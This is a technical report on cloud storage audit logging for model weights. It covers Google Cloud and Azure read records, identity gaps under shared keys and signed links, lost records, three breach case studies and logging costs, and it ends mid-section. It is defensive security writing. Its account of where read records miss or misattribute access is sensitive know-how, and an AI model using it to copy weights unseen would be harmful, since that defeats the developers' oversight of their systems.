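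Detailed audit logging mode might help distinguish metadata views from downloads. According to Google Cloud, this optional setting adds details about requests and responses to Cloud Storage audit logs. Google doesn't promise that these details separate the two kinds of read, so a developer would have to test it by viewing a harmless file's metadata, downloading the same file, and comparing the log entries.

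If the log entries don't clearly show whether a caller downloaded a file or only read its metadata, the number of entries can help. Dozens of entries for one file within a few seconds probably mean that the caller was downloading it in pieces. A single entry could be either a metadata request or a download of the whole file. The usage log would distinguish the two by response size, because the response to a metadata request is tiny compared with a weight file.

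Copying is easier to recognize because Google Cloud now documents a `destination` field that identifies the bucket receiving the copy. Mitiga had captioned its sample log entry as containing no data beyond "Get Object". The release notes don't date the new field, so it isn't clear whether Google added it in response to Mitiga's advisory.

### The two entries behind a copy

When somebody copies an object within Cloud Storage, the service both reads and writes data, and each step produces its own log entry. Suppose a researcher copies a weight file from `example-weights` to a bucket called `example-evals` in the same project. With both log types on, the log would contain:

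| | Read entry | Write entry |
|---|---|---|
| Log type | DATA_READ | DATA_WRITE |
| What it records | A read of the file in `example-weights` | The creation of a file in `example-evals` |
| `destination` field | `example-evals` | Not needed |

If the developer had turned on only DATA_READ, it should still get the read entry, which shows where the file went. If it had turned on only DATA_WRITE, it would know that a new file had appeared in `example-evals` but would lack the entry with the `destination` field. A reviewer counting reads should count only DATA_READ entries, because counting both types would make one copy look like two reads.

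Google Cloud writes each Data Access entry to the project whose data the caller accessed. If a developer copied weights to an outside testing institute's bucket, the read entry would go to the developer's project and the write entry presumably to the institute's, provided each had turned on the relevant log type. The developer would know which bucket received its weights, but would need the institute's logs to find out who read them afterwards.

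The field helps only with copies made inside Cloud Storage. For an ordinary download, the log entry can identify the caller and sometimes includes the caller's network address, but it doesn't show what happened to the file next.

### Attaching a reason to a read

Since 2023, Cloud Storage has let callers attach their own information to a request, which Google Cloud then stores in the audit entry. A program does this by sending a header, which is a labeled line of text that accompanies a web request. A job that loads weights for a test might send:

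```text
x-goog-custom-audit-job: eval-4471
x-goog-custom-audit-user: researcher-17
x-goog-custom-audit-justification: Safety test of run 12
```

Each request can carry up to four of these labels, and each value can be up to 1,200 characters. That is enough for a job number, a name, a ticket and a short explanation.

Custom headers could solve much of the problem of shared accounts, such as the one that forty researchers used in the earlier example. If the system that launches the jobs added the researcher's name to every request, each log entry would identify both the account and the person, and the developer would no longer have to search a separate record of who launched which job.

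The labels are only as reliable as the program that sends them. Google Cloud authenticates the account but cannot verify that `researcher-17` asked for the file or that the stated reason is true. The job launcher should therefore fill in the labels automatically, and the developer should investigate any read of the weights that lacks them.

For outside access, the developer can set the label itself. Cloud Storage supports signed URLs, which give temporary access to whoever holds them. Whoever creates the URL can include a custom audit label in the signed part, so the recipient can't change the label without making the URL invalid. If the developer gave each testing institute a URL labeled with the institute's name, the log entry for every read through that URL would include that name. The developer still couldn't tell from the log whether the institute had passed the URL to someone else.

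## Azure Blob Storage: resource logs

A developer that keeps its weights on Azure can log every read and still not know who made each one, because some credentials that Azure accepts identify only a shared secret. Azure customers also turn on read logging separately for each storage account, so a new account is easy to miss. On Google Cloud, one setting covers a whole project.

### Turning on StorageRead

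Azure collects the activity log automatically, and Microsoft doesn't charge to copy it into a Log Analytics workspace, Azure's searchable store for logs. To keep records of blob reads, a customer has to create a diagnostic setting, which specifies the categories of records to collect and where to send them.

Blob Storage has three resource log categories: StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete. Any claim about reads depends on StorageRead. StorageWrite is also worth collecting because Microsoft counts CopyBlob, which copies a blob within Azure, as a write. A developer that collected only StorageRead might not learn where its weights had been copied.

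Customers can also choose a preset category group, "allLogs" or "audit". Microsoft decides what each group contains and can change it later. An older version of Microsoft's guide to diagnostic settings warns that the audit group might not satisfy auditing standards, so it's safer to select StorageRead by name or select every category.

The setting also needs at least one destination. The main ones are:

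| Destination | Main use | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log Analytics workspace | Searches and alerts | A filter in the workspace can drop records |
| Storage account | Long-term archive | The account's firewall can block delivery |
| Event hub (a service that streams data to other systems) | Feeding an outside security tool | The event hub's firewall can block delivery |

An administrator has to allow "trusted Microsoft services" through the archive's firewall so that it doesn't block the logs. Someone who tightens the archive's network rules to protect the read records, without knowing about this exception, could stop new records from arriving.

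According to Microsoft, diagnostic settings can't filter within a category, so they can't exclude a busy serving role the way an event selector on Amazon can. A transformation, which is a rule that changes or drops records on their way into a Log Analytics workspace, can exclude the role later. Microsoft lists StorageRead among the categories that support transformations. A reviewer who sees StorageRead turned on should therefore also ask for the workspace's transformations, or look at a second copy of the records in a storage account. Microsoft charges a fee to export that copy.

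Records should start to arrive within 90 minutes of someone creating the diagnostic setting. If none arrive within 24 hours, either Azure has generated no logs or the routing is broken. A developer can tell which by downloading a harmless file and looking for the record.

### New storage accounts

Suppose a developer has three storage accounts that hold weights, all with StorageRead turned on. On June 1, a research team creates a fourth account for testing and copies a model into it. On June 20, somebody notices that the account has no diagnostic setting and adds one. The records from the other three accounts look normal throughout, but the developer has no read records for the new copy from the first 19 days, and the new setting can't recover them.

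Azure Policy, a service that applies rules to a customer's resources, can add the setting automatically. Binadox, a company that sells cloud management software, calls this the most effective way to "ensure 100% logging coverage". This is good advice, but the figure can refer only to the share of accounts that have a setting, not the share of reads that are logged. Even with a policy, logging may have a short gap while Azure creates the setting and starts to deliver records. The research team could avoid this gap by waiting for a test read to appear in the log before copying in any weights.

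Administrators can also add a setting in the wrong place. A storage account can hold files, queues and tables as well as blobs, and Microsoft attaches the StorageRead category for blobs to the account's blob service. A setting on the account itself collects only metrics, so anyone checking coverage should look at the blob service of each account.

Settings can also disappear if a resource's full identifier contains accented letters, which settings don't support. Microsoft lists this as a known cause. The identifier includes the name of the resource group, the folder-like unit that contains the resource. Customers can't rename a resource group, so if its name contains accented letters, they have to move the resource to another group.

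### What the record shows about a read

Azure logs a read of a blob's contents as GetBlob and a read of its properties as GetBlobProperties, so an investigator can tell from the operation name whether a caller requested a weight file or only its properties. Google's read records don't make this distinction as clearly. Azure also has a category for anonymous requests, whereas Google Cloud writes no entries for reads of public objects.

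The `downloadRange` field helps an investigator determine whether a large file was copied in full. If a program fetches a five-gigabyte weight file in 64-mebibyte pieces, the log contains 75 records. The first has the range `bytes=0-67108863`, and the second starts at byte 67,108,864. Ranges that together cover the whole file are better evidence of a full copy than a byte total that matches the file's size.

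The range shows only which part of the blob the caller requested. The `responseBodySize` field gives the number of bytes in the response, so the investigator should check that it matches the length of the range. If the connection broke partway through, the status code may be "Unknown", and the caller probably fetched that range again.

A gap in the ranges could mean either that the caller never requested that part of the file or that the record of the request is missing.

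### Microsoft's statement on lost records

According to Microsoft's *Resource logs in Azure Monitor*, resource logs "aren't completely lossless". They travel through a store-and-forward system, in which each component holds a record and then passes it on. The system has redundancy and retries, but Microsoft says it "doesn't provide transactional guarantees", which would make a read and its record succeed or fail together. Azure can therefore serve a weight file even if the record of the read is later lost.

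Microsoft says it prioritizes fixing persistent causes of log data loss, but that temporary faults may still cause small losses. Its older guide, *Create diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*, said more directly that "it's not possible to guarantee 100% data transfer of logs between endpoints". A developer on Azure therefore can't cite a guarantee from the provider that its read records are complete, and neither can a developer that relies on Amazon's server access logs.

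As on Amazon, small, scattered losses of log records wouldn't hide the copying of a whole model, but a longer failure might. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* describes a September 2024 incident that left several Microsoft services with incomplete logs. The sign-in logs of Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service, may have had gaps. The incident suggests that losses inside Microsoft aren't always small, though it isn't evidence that anyone lost records of blob reads. Missing sign-in logs would also make it harder for an investigator with complete read records to work out who was behind the reads.

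When Azure archives resource logs to a storage account, it starts a new file every hour and files each record by the time it arrived. Microsoft's *Send Azure resource logs to Log Analytics workspaces* notes that a file can therefore contain records from outside its hour. The record of a read at 10:58 might well be in the 11:00 file, so an investigator should check the neighboring files before deciding that a record is lost.

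The developer can roughly check for lost log records by comparing the log with Azure's automatic metrics, which count requests per minute by operation and outcome. If the metrics count 40,000 successful GetBlob requests in a day and the log holds 39,990, the developer has probably lost a few records. Microsoft doesn't present the metrics as a check on the logs, though, so a small mismatch could also come from differences in how the two systems count. If the log holds only 31,000, something has gone badly wrong, and the per-minute counts should show roughly when.

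### The same read under three kinds of credential

Suppose a program downloads the same piece of a weight file three times, each time with a different kind of credential. The table shows part of the log record for each download. The fields follow Microsoft's reference for Blob Storage logs, but the values are invented and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entra ID | Account key | Shared access signature |
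|---|---|---|---|
| `operationName` | GetBlob | GetBlob | GetBlob |
| `downloadRange` | bytes=0-67108863 | bytes=0-67108863 | bytes=0-67108863 |
| `callerIpAddress` | 192.0.2.10:50112 | 192.0.2.10:50140 | 192.0.2.10:50171 |
| `identity / type` | OAuth | Account Key | SAS Key |
| `requester / objectId` | 7c1e40d2… | Empty | Empty |
| `principals / type` | ServicePrincipal | Empty | Empty |
| `tokenHash` | E19B… | key1(5A7F…) | key1(5A7F…),SasSignature(C208…) |

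All three records are equally good evidence that the read took place. They differ in what they reveal about the caller.

A program that uses Entra ID first signs in and receives a temporary OAuth token. The log record then includes the principal's object ID, which an administrator can look up in Entra to find the account's name. Microsoft recommends relying on the object ID because the record doesn't always include a readable name. The name will probably appear for a human user, but it won't for a managed identity that the customer created for a program, and it may not for a caller from another organization.

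The tenant ID field identifies the organization that the caller signed in to, so reads by an outside testing institute should stand out from the developer's own. The role assignment ID field identifies the grant of access that allowed the read. The investigator can look up that grant in the activity log to find out who made it and when.

The object ID can't distinguish between researchers who launch jobs under one shared identity. Azure's records also include a `clientRequestId`, which the calling program can set. A job launcher could put a job number there, much as it could in a custom audit header on Google Cloud, though both are only as reliable as the launcher.

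Each storage account has two secret account keys, and a program that holds either one can read everything in the account. Microsoft calls authorization with these keys Shared Key. The log record shows which key the program used and includes a hash of it. The hash changes when the developer replaces the key, so an investigator can tell whether a read used the old key or the new one. But the record doesn't identify the person or program that used the key. If the same key is in the configuration of several hundred serving machines and on a few researchers' laptops, all reads made with it look the same in the identity fields.

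Microsoft suggests using the caller's IP address and user agent to help identify the source of a request. These may be enough to distinguish a laptop at home from a serving machine in a data center. They are much less useful when many programs share one address, and the user agent is only text that the caller's own software supplies.

A **shared access signature** is a signed link that lets whoever holds it perform certain operations, usually for a limited time. Azure logs a hash of the signature instead of the signature itself, because otherwise anyone who could read the log could use the link. If the link was signed with an account key, the record also contains a hash of that key.

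To match reads to recipients, the developer has to give each recipient a separate link and keep a list of who got which. The list should contain the SHA-256 hash of each link's decoded signature, because the log records that hash.

If the hash C208… is listed next to the testing institute's name, the read came through the institute's link, but the developer still doesn't know which employee made it. If the developer sent the same link to three institutes, it can't even tell which institute made the read.

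The developer has to keep this list because Azure doesn't record the creation of a link. Anyone who holds the account key can sign one on their own computer without contacting Azure, so it appears in neither the activity log nor the resource log until someone uses it. An unfamiliar hash in the resource log means that somebody issued a link without adding it to the list, and the developer can't turn the hash back into a name.

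### When someone retrieves the account key

The activity log can help identify who had the key. Asking Azure for an account's keys is a control-plane operation called List Keys, so the log should record it even if the customer has never created a diagnostic setting. The entry gives the time, the storage account and, if the caller signed in through Entra, the caller's object ID. It doesn't contain the keys.

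Suppose the activity log shows that an administrator retrieved the keys at 09:30, and the resource log shows that somebody read a weight file with key1 at 10:05. The administrator is an obvious person to ask, but the entries don't prove that they read the file. List Keys returns both keys, and an account key works until somebody replaces it. The reader at 10:05 could have retrieved key1 months earlier. They could also have found it in a configuration file or an old message, in which case Azure would have no record of how they got it. Scripts and management tools also retrieve keys routinely, so there may be many people and programs to consider.

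The investigator can narrow the list if the developer replaced the keys recently. Anyone who read the weights with the new key must have obtained it after the replacement, directly or through someone else. The investigator can start with the List Keys entries since then, provided the developer also knows where its own programs stored the new key.

### Closing the gap in identity

Microsoft advises customers who want to audit by identity to move to Entra and turn off Shared Key access. Turning it off also disables links signed with an account key. Programs that still depend on the keys will stop working, which is probably why some customers delay the change. The automatic metrics count requests by type of authentication, so a developer can watch the count for account keys fall to zero before making the change.

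For a storage account that holds model weights, this seems well worth doing, but it can't improve existing records. If 75 old records cover every byte of a weight file and all contain the hash of key1, the developer can show that somebody requested the whole file. But if several hundred machines and a few researchers had that key at the time, more read records of the same kind won't show which of them requested it.

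## What storage logs showed after the Capital One, LastPass and Ubiquiti breaches

Court and regulatory documents on three thefts from companies that used Amazon's cloud provide rare evidence of what investigators could learn from the logs. In all three cases, the thief used credentials that Amazon's systems accepted. The documents don't name the logs that recorded the copying, so readers have to infer from the findings what kind of record the investigators probably had.

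### Capital One: one role and one file

In July 2019 the FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, and accused her of copying credit card applications that Capital One, an American bank, kept in cloud storage. An indictment the following month put the number of affected customers and applicants at more than 106 million, as Morris (2019) reported in Fortune. FBI agent Martini (2019) set out the evidence from the logs in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*. The complaint's claims are allegations, and most of those about the logs come from Capital One.

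Capital One learned of the theft on July 17, when a stranger emailed to warn of leaked S3 data on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The GitHub file, dated April 21, held a list of more than 700 of the bank's buckets, along with commands that obtained credentials for one of the bank's roles, listed the buckets and copied data from them. Capital One confirmed that the commands worked and compared the file with its logs.

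The findings would have needed different kinds of record:

| What Capital One reported from its logs | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| The role listed the company's buckets on March 22 and April 21 | A management event, which CloudTrail logs by default |
| The role copied data from certain buckets on March 22 | Records of object reads |
| The role accessed one particular file on March 22, and at no other time between January 1 and July 20 | Records that name the file, kept for more than six months |

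The default log could have supplied only part of this evidence. CloudTrail's Event history goes back 90 days, and AP reported that Capital One dated its discovery of the weakness to July 19. By then the March 22 listings were 119 days old and would no longer have appeared. The April 21 listing was 89 days old and would have been visible for about another day. Capital One must therefore have kept some logs for longer than the default. It also needed a record of reads to determine anything about individual files.

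Those records could have been CloudTrail data events or server access logs. The complaint refers only to "logs" and never mentions CloudTrail. If the bank encrypted its files with keys in AWS's Key Management Service, decryption requests could also have left a trace. The case is reasonable evidence that the bank had some record of reads, but not that it had turned on data events.

The complaint says somebody copied the data by executing a "Sync Command" a number of times. In AWS's command-line software, a sync command runs on the caller's computer and sends S3 separate requests to list and download files. S3 receives only these requests, not the command itself. Capital One probably recognized the command from a series of downloads, with help from the copy of the command on GitHub.

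For a developer protecting model weights, the most interesting statement in the complaint is that the role accessed the single file only once in more than six months. This means there were no other reads in that period, which can be established only if the log was complete for that role and file. The complaint contains no evidence that it was. None was needed, because the FBI only had to show probable cause and had other evidence about the same file. On July 4, a user whose name matched Thompson's had posted a message asking for information about it.

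The claim also covers only one role and one file, so it doesn't exclude reads of that file by other roles. To say that nobody had copied a model, a developer would have to make the same kind of claim about every principal and every weight file.

As the complaint describes them, the logs did not establish how much data was copied or from which buckets. The complaint gives no count of files or bytes. The list on GitHub had more than 700 names, but the role could copy only from buckets it had permission to read, and the complaint says only that data came from "certain" of them. Capital One's estimate that the data covered tens of millions of applications presumably came from examining its own copies of the files.

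The logs recorded the name of the role the intruder used and a set of network addresses, but the addresses belonged to a commercial privacy service and to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The FBI identified Thompson mainly through material outside the bank's logs. The address of the GitHub page, which was linked to her résumé, contained her full name, and a user called "erratic" had posted a list of files that referred to the role. Agents also found items mentioning Capital One on devices in her home.

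### LastPass: a backup copied over five weeks

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted "vaults". In 2022 it kept backups of its customer database in S3 buckets. An attacker stole source code and some encrypted credentials from the company in August, then took over a senior engineer's home computer and captured the password to the vault that held his work credentials, including the remaining keys to the backups. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), by LastPass's chief executive, lists what the attacker took, including backups of all customer vault data, but doesn't cover which reads the company had logged.

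The fullest account of the dates comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, which fined LastPass's UK company about £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) and the documents it cites give this sequence:

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 19 | The attacker starts to copy the backup database |
| September 15 | LastPass announces the result of its investigation into the source code theft |
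| September 22 | The copying ends |
| October 15 | An automated AWS alert reports unusual activity |
| October 26 | The attacker is active for the last time, as far as LastPass knows |
| November 2 | LastPass's security team learns of the alert |
| December 15 | Information from AWS confirms that the attacker copied the database |

In the September 15 announcement, Toubba wrote that there was "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data". This was accurate about the incident he was describing, the theft of source code, and the ICO also found that the attacker took no customer data in it. But by then the attacker was using what they had stolen and had been copying customer data for almost four weeks. LastPass apparently didn't know about the copying, but customers who took the announcement as reassurance about their data would have been misled.

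According to the ICO, "AWS logs" show that the attacker used the stolen keys to copy the database from a particular bucket between August 19 and September 22. The ICO doesn't name the type of log. Key Management Service entries, a possible source in the Capital One case, are unlikely here because LastPass encrypted the backups with a key that the caller has to supply with each request. S3 doesn't contact the Key Management Service to decrypt such files, so reading them leaves no entry there. The dates probably came from data events, server access logs or some record that AWS itself held.

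On November 30, LastPass told the ICO that there was "at least a possibility" that the attacker had accessed personal data. It couldn't confirm the copying until AWS sent more information two weeks later, in December. The ICO doesn't describe this information. LastPass may have had its own read records all along and needed help to interpret them, or it may have lacked records that AWS could supply. Developers have little reason to rely on the second possibility, because nothing in the case suggests that AWS keeps a full set of read records for customers who haven't turned them on.

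It's also unclear who copied the backups. Toubba wrote that the attacker's identity and motive remained unknown, and the ICO said it had no evidence confirming that the same person or group carried out both incidents.

### Why LastPass didn't notice

Sophos (2023) dated LastPass's separate technical account of the second incident to February 27, 2023. IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked* quotes the company as saying that "alerting and logging was enabled during these events". But the attacker's behavior didn't stand out at the time because the attacker was using the engineer's valid credentials in a shared storage environment. Investigators at first found it hard to "differentiate between threat actor activity and ongoing legitimate activity".

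This was probably harder because the engineer's job involved the storage system, so some activity under his credentials was to be expected. LastPass also shared the storage with its parent company, GoTo, which later disclosed that the attacker had taken its encrypted backups too, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An analyst at one company might not have known what was normal for the other.

GuardDuty, an AWS service that looks for suspicious activity, exposed the attacker by raising an alert when they tried to use access roles for unauthorized actions, Computer Weekly reported. The first of these alerts came 23 days after the copying had ended. An attacker who had read the backups and left might not have set off an alert.

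The attacker had already been inactive for a week when LastPass's security team learned of the alerts. LastPass then lost another 18 days. The team couldn't tell whether the activity was legitimate, so it wrote to a mailing list for cloud staff. All but one of the people on the list worked for GoTo, and the ICO describes a period of confusion over who should investigate.

### Telling a theft from ordinary work

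When a thief uses valid credentials, nothing in the read record marks the request as theft. An investigator has to look for unusual details in the record, such as the time or network address, or for unusual patterns across many records.

Logs are easiest to interpret when a principal normally does only a few things. The Capital One role had "WAF" in its name, which usually stands for web application firewall, a filter for web traffic. According to the bank, the role did not ordinarily list buckets, so a single listing was suspicious even without a record of what followed. The role's one access to the file in six months was suspicious for the same reason. A person or program still has to review such evidence, and the complaint doesn't mention any alert in the nearly four months between the copying and the email from outside.

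A person with varied duties, such as the LastPass engineer, is harder to judge. Model weights add a different difficulty, because the programs that serve a model routinely read the whole model. Suppose the serving machines load a model 200 times in one day under a shared role, and a thief with that role's credentials downloads it once. The log then contains 201 complete reads, an increase of half a percent. An alert on total volume that was sensitive enough to catch this would also go off every time the company added a few machines.

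The developer has a better chance if it can compare the read records with another source. If the system that starts serving machines recorded 200 starts, one of the loads has no matching start and needs an explanation. The extra load might come from a retry after a crash, so someone would have to investigate some harmless mismatches. The developer can also check network addresses, since a load from an address that has never belonged to a serving machine deserves attention whatever the day's total.

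Read records are more useful once investigators know what to look for. LastPass wrote that the attacker's behavior "became clearer in retrospect", and Capital One worked backward from a file on GitHub that identified the role and the commands. Both companies could date the copying long afterwards, which they could hardly have done without some record of reads. A developer with a full set of records could therefore answer questions about a suspected theft, but it might not have noticed the theft on its own.

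### Ubiquiti: an administrator and his own logs

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York technology company and administered its AWS systems. In December 2020 he downloaded gigabytes of confidential data from the company's AWS and GitHub servers. He then joined the team responding to the breach and, while on it, anonymously demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million. These details come from *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, a press release about the indictment from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The press release refers to his employer only as "Company-1", but Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) identifies it as Ubiquiti, a networking equipment maker.

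The indictment alleges that Sharp altered log retention policies and other files to conceal what he had done, which prosecutors described as damage to the company's computers. Sharp later pleaded guilty to wire fraud, making false statements and intentionally damaging a protected computer, and received a six-year sentence.

The press release contains less about reads than the documents in the other two cases. It doesn't name a log, list the files Sharp copied or state whether the company permanently lost any records. Some evidence of his connections must have survived, because investigators knew that his home IP address was briefly visible during the copying. He otherwise connected through a commercial privacy service, and the FBI had records showing that he bought a subscription to it in July 2020.

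That evidence was important because Sharp blamed someone else. After the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that an outsider had taken full control of the company's AWS accounts. Since he had used credentials that came with his job, a record of the principal would have fitted both his story and the prosecutors'. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20 percent after the articles appeared. Readers outside the company had no independent evidence about who had accessed the data, so they had little basis for deciding whom to believe.

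The Ubiquiti case bears most on the fifth of the six conditions for claiming that every read was recorded, which is that the records survive unaltered. A company that logged every read may still be unable to support the claim if its storage administrators can also change how long the logs are kept. Sharp was also helping to respond to the breach he had caused, which made the problem worse. The usual remedy is to copy the logs to an account that the storage administrators don't control and have someone else review the copy.

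The default logs help somewhat here, because changing how long a log is kept is usually a configuration change. An investigator may be able to find out who changed the setting and when, even if the read records are gone. This evidence would give the developer good reason to withdraw a claim about reads, but it couldn't replace the missing records.

### Thefts that leave less evidence

Three cases are too few to show how often companies have logs of object reads after a theft, and these three probably make such logs look more common than they are. Capital One could tell the FBI which role had read a file and on what day, and the ICO could state when the copying of LastPass's backups began and ended. When a company lacks such logs, prosecutors and regulators have less to publish, and the company may not know that anything happened.

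Morris reported that, according to the indictment, Thompson's wider attack affected more than 30 other businesses, government agencies and schools. The indictment didn't name them or describe any data she might have taken from them. Prosecutors could have had many reasons for leaving out these details, so their absence doesn't show that the other victims lacked read records. But if some of them did, public accounts of their cases would look much like this, mentioning a victim without saying what the intruder had read.

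Thieves also differ in how much their own behavior reveals. Whoever posted the Capital One file on GitHub left it where a stranger could find it, the LastPass attacker later tried something that triggered an alert, and Sharp asked Ubiquiti for money. Someone who copied a model's weights and ran them quietly on their own machines might do none of these things. If the developer had kept the default logging settings, the theft might never reach a court or a regulator.

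## How many read records one model produces and what they cost

Cost is the obvious reason to leave read logging off or to exclude the busiest account from it. The model's size, how often machines load it, and how much data each request fetches are enough to roughly estimate the bill.

### A hypothetical model

A hypothetical developer stores 2 TB of model weights. Its serving machines fetch them in ranged reads of 16 MB, so loading the full model once takes 125,000 requests, each of which produces one read record. If the machines together load the model 1,000 times a day, they produce 125 million records a day, or about 1,450 per second.

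AWS charges mainly per event, but Google and Microsoft charge by volume, so the example also assumes that each record is 1.5 kB. *Estimating Azure Diagnostics Cost* (hspinto, 2022), a post by a Microsoft employee, reports a measured average of 912 bytes for records from Key Vault, Azure's store for keys and passwords, and about 2 kB for records from Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. Records of blob reads may differ in size from both. A developer can get a better figure with the post's method of turning on logging for one typical resource, measuring the average record size, and multiplying it by the expected number of records.

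At 1.5 kB each, the records of one full copy take up 187.5 MB. A day's records take up 187.5 GB, and a year's records take up about 68 TB, 34 times the size of the model.

### What each provider charges

AWS still lists data events at $0.10 per 100,000, so CloudTrail would charge about 13 cents to log a full copy and $125 for a day. Storing the log files costs extra. CloudTrail compresses them, and AWS says the unzipped data is typically five to ten times larger, so a year of records would take up 7 to 14 TB. At an assumed $0.023 per gigabyte per month, keeping each record for a year would add $1,900 to $3,800 to annual event charges of about $45,600. The assumed rate comes from an AWS pricing example for older logs in CloudTrail Lake, AWS's searchable log store.

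Server access logs have no event charge. If their records were also 1.5 kB each and uncompressed, storing a year's worth for a year would cost about $19,000.

Google Cloud charges $0.50 per gibibyte (about 7 percent more than a gigabyte) to store log entries, after a free 50 gibibytes per project each month. At that rate, the read records cost $87 a day before the free allotment. The price covers 30 days of retention, which is also the default for the log bucket that receives read records. Admin Activity entries, which record configuration changes, are kept for 400 days at no charge. A developer who logs every read but keeps the default retention could therefore discover a theft two months later and have only the configuration changes to examine. Keeping the read records for a year costs another $0.01 per gibibyte per month, or about $7,000 for a year's records.

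Azure's price depends heavily on where the records go. Microsoft's *Azure Monitor pricing* lists three plans for Log Analytics, the fullest of which is called Analytics. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum, answering a question from Bhagat (2025, *Need exact cost estimation for LWA with 100 Debian VMs*), gave typical rates for the eastern US of $2.30 per gigabyte, plus $0.10 per gigabyte per month after the first 31 days. At those rates, the hypothetical developer would pay $431 a day before any extra retention. A practitioner's blog post, *The hidden cost of just turn on logging in Azure* (2026), calls routing everything to the Analytics plan without thinking "the most expensive possible choice".

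The actual Analytics bill may be lower, because Microsoft doesn't charge for some standard columns or for the formatting around each record. The billable size is often less than half the full size, so if 1.5 kB is the full size, the bill could fall by half. The Basic plan also accepts blob read records. groundcover's *How to reduce log ingestion costs* (2026), a guide from a monitoring company, lists the Basic price as about $0.50 per gigabyte, though customers also pay for each search.

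The developer could instead send the records straight to a storage account. This used to be free for some Azure services, but Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings FAQ* confirms that export charges extend to all remaining resource types from May 2026, except for log categories that Microsoft exempts. StorageRead isn't exempt, as Microsoft marks it as a category that costs money to export. The start date may vary, since Microsoft's FAQ for Azure's cloud in China gives June 15, 2026. The rate also varies by region. Pump's *Azure Monitor Pricing*, a vendor's guide, gives about $0.25 per gigabyte, which is enough for a rough estimate but not for a budget.

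The table combines these prices for the hypothetical model. The last column includes a year's storage and assumes files in the Azure storage account are uncompressed.

| Where the records go | One full copy | One day | A year's records, each kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail, to an S3 bucket | $0.13 | $125 | $49,000 |
| Google Cloud log bucket | $0.09 | $87 | $39,000 |
| Azure Log Analytics, Analytics plan | $0.43 | $431 | $233,000 |
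| Azure storage account | $0.05 | $47 | $36,000 |

These are list prices, and a large customer would probably pay less. The Ubiquiti case is a good reason to keep a second copy of the logs where storage administrators can't alter or delete it, but that can cost extra. Google Cloud charges again for every log bucket that receives an entry, and AWS charges the data event fee again if a second trail delivers the same events. Copying finished log files to another account should be cheaper. If someone shortens the retention period on Google Cloud, the customer has seven days to recover the expired entries by lengthening it again.

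### The same copies with larger reads

Suppose the hypothetical 2 TB is stored in 200 files of 10 GB, and the serving machines request each file whole. Copying the model once produces 200 records, and loading it 1,000 times a day produces 200,000. CloudTrail's daily charge falls from $125 to 20 cents, and the Analytics plan's falls from $431 to 69 cents. Google Cloud would store about 8.5 gibibytes of logs a month, which fits in the free allotment if the project logs little else.

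The machines have loaded exactly as much data as before. The number of records depends on a setting in the software that fetches the files, so it's a poor guide to the number of copies:

| Records found | If each read fetched 16 MB | If each read fetched a 10 GB file |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.2 GB, or 0.16% of the model | One full copy |
| 125,000 | One full copy | 625 full copies |

To count copies, a reviewer therefore has to add up the bytes sent and divide by 2 TB. The reviewer can get the byte counts from CloudTrail records on AWS, from Azure's records, and from the usage logs on Google Cloud.

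Increasing the read size can also cut the bill without losing coverage. If the developer raised it from 16 MB to 64 MB, CloudTrail would charge $31 a day and still record every read. Engineers choose the read size for speed, so changing it may slow transfers, and a broken connection wastes more data when reads are larger. But a team that finds read logging too expensive should test larger reads before it starts logging fewer of them.

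### Whether the bill is large

A few hundred thousand dollars a year is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, though it would be a lot for most storage logs. California's statute sets its threshold for such models at 10^26 operations. Assuming each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that much computing takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A year of CloudTrail records would cost 0.04 percent of that amount, and a year in Azure's Analytics plan would cost 0.17 percent. Even if the training run cost a tenth of this estimate, the Azure bill would be under 2 percent of the training cost.

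Logging costs grow with serving, though, so it is fairer to compare them with the cost of the serving machines. Holding 2 TB of weights in memory takes at least sixteen chips with 128 GB each, which together cost $32 an hour at the same assumed price. Logging one load of the model onto these chips costs about 13 cents with CloudTrail and 64 cents with the Analytics plan, including a year's storage. Even if the machines reloaded the model every hour, logging would add only 0.4 to 2 percent to the cost of the chips. This share doesn't rise as the developer grows, because every extra load needs chips as well as records.

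The cost argument is much stronger when a program reads in small pieces. At 1 MB per read, reading one copy of the hypothetical model produces 2 million records. CloudTrail would charge $2 for them, and the Analytics plan about $10 with a year's retention, nearly a third of what the chips cost for that first hour. That bill would be a real problem for a team, although larger reads or a cheaper destination for the records would solve most of it.

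Logging reads of training data can also raise the bill, because a training job may read far more objects from its datasets than from checkpoints. An event selector on AWS can exclude the datasets, but Google Cloud's project-wide setting would log those reads too if the developer kept the datasets in the same project as the weights. Putting the weights in their own project is a fairly simple fix, and the developer would not then have to choose between a large bill and no read records.

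If a company can afford to train and serve such a model, the price of the records is a weak reason to go without them.

### The burden of searching them

The number of records is a better objection. The hypothetical developer would collect about 46 billion a year, and an investigator couldn't read even one day's worth.

Searches are cheap. Google Cloud and Azure's Analytics plan don't charge for queries, and CloudTrail Lake charges $0.005 per gigabyte scanned. Searching the whole year's records once would cost about $340, even if CloudTrail Lake didn't compress them. Staff time to review alerts is harder to find. If an alert rule wrongly flags one record in a million, the team gets 125 false alarms a day and will soon stop looking at them. With whole-file reads, the same rule would raise one false alarm every five days.

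Before anyone reviews the records, a program could group them into loads by adding up the bytes read in each machine's session and writing one line per load. The team would then have about 1,000 lines a day, nearly all showing close to 2 TB, which it could match against the list of serving machines that started. AWS sells ready-made summaries of data events for $0.03 per 100,000 events analyzed, or $37.50 a day in this example. But those summaries don't show which caller read which object, so the developer would still have to write its own program.

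Somebody has to write and maintain that program and investigate loads that match nothing. For a small security team, this work probably costs more than the logging.

### What a team loses by excluding the serving role

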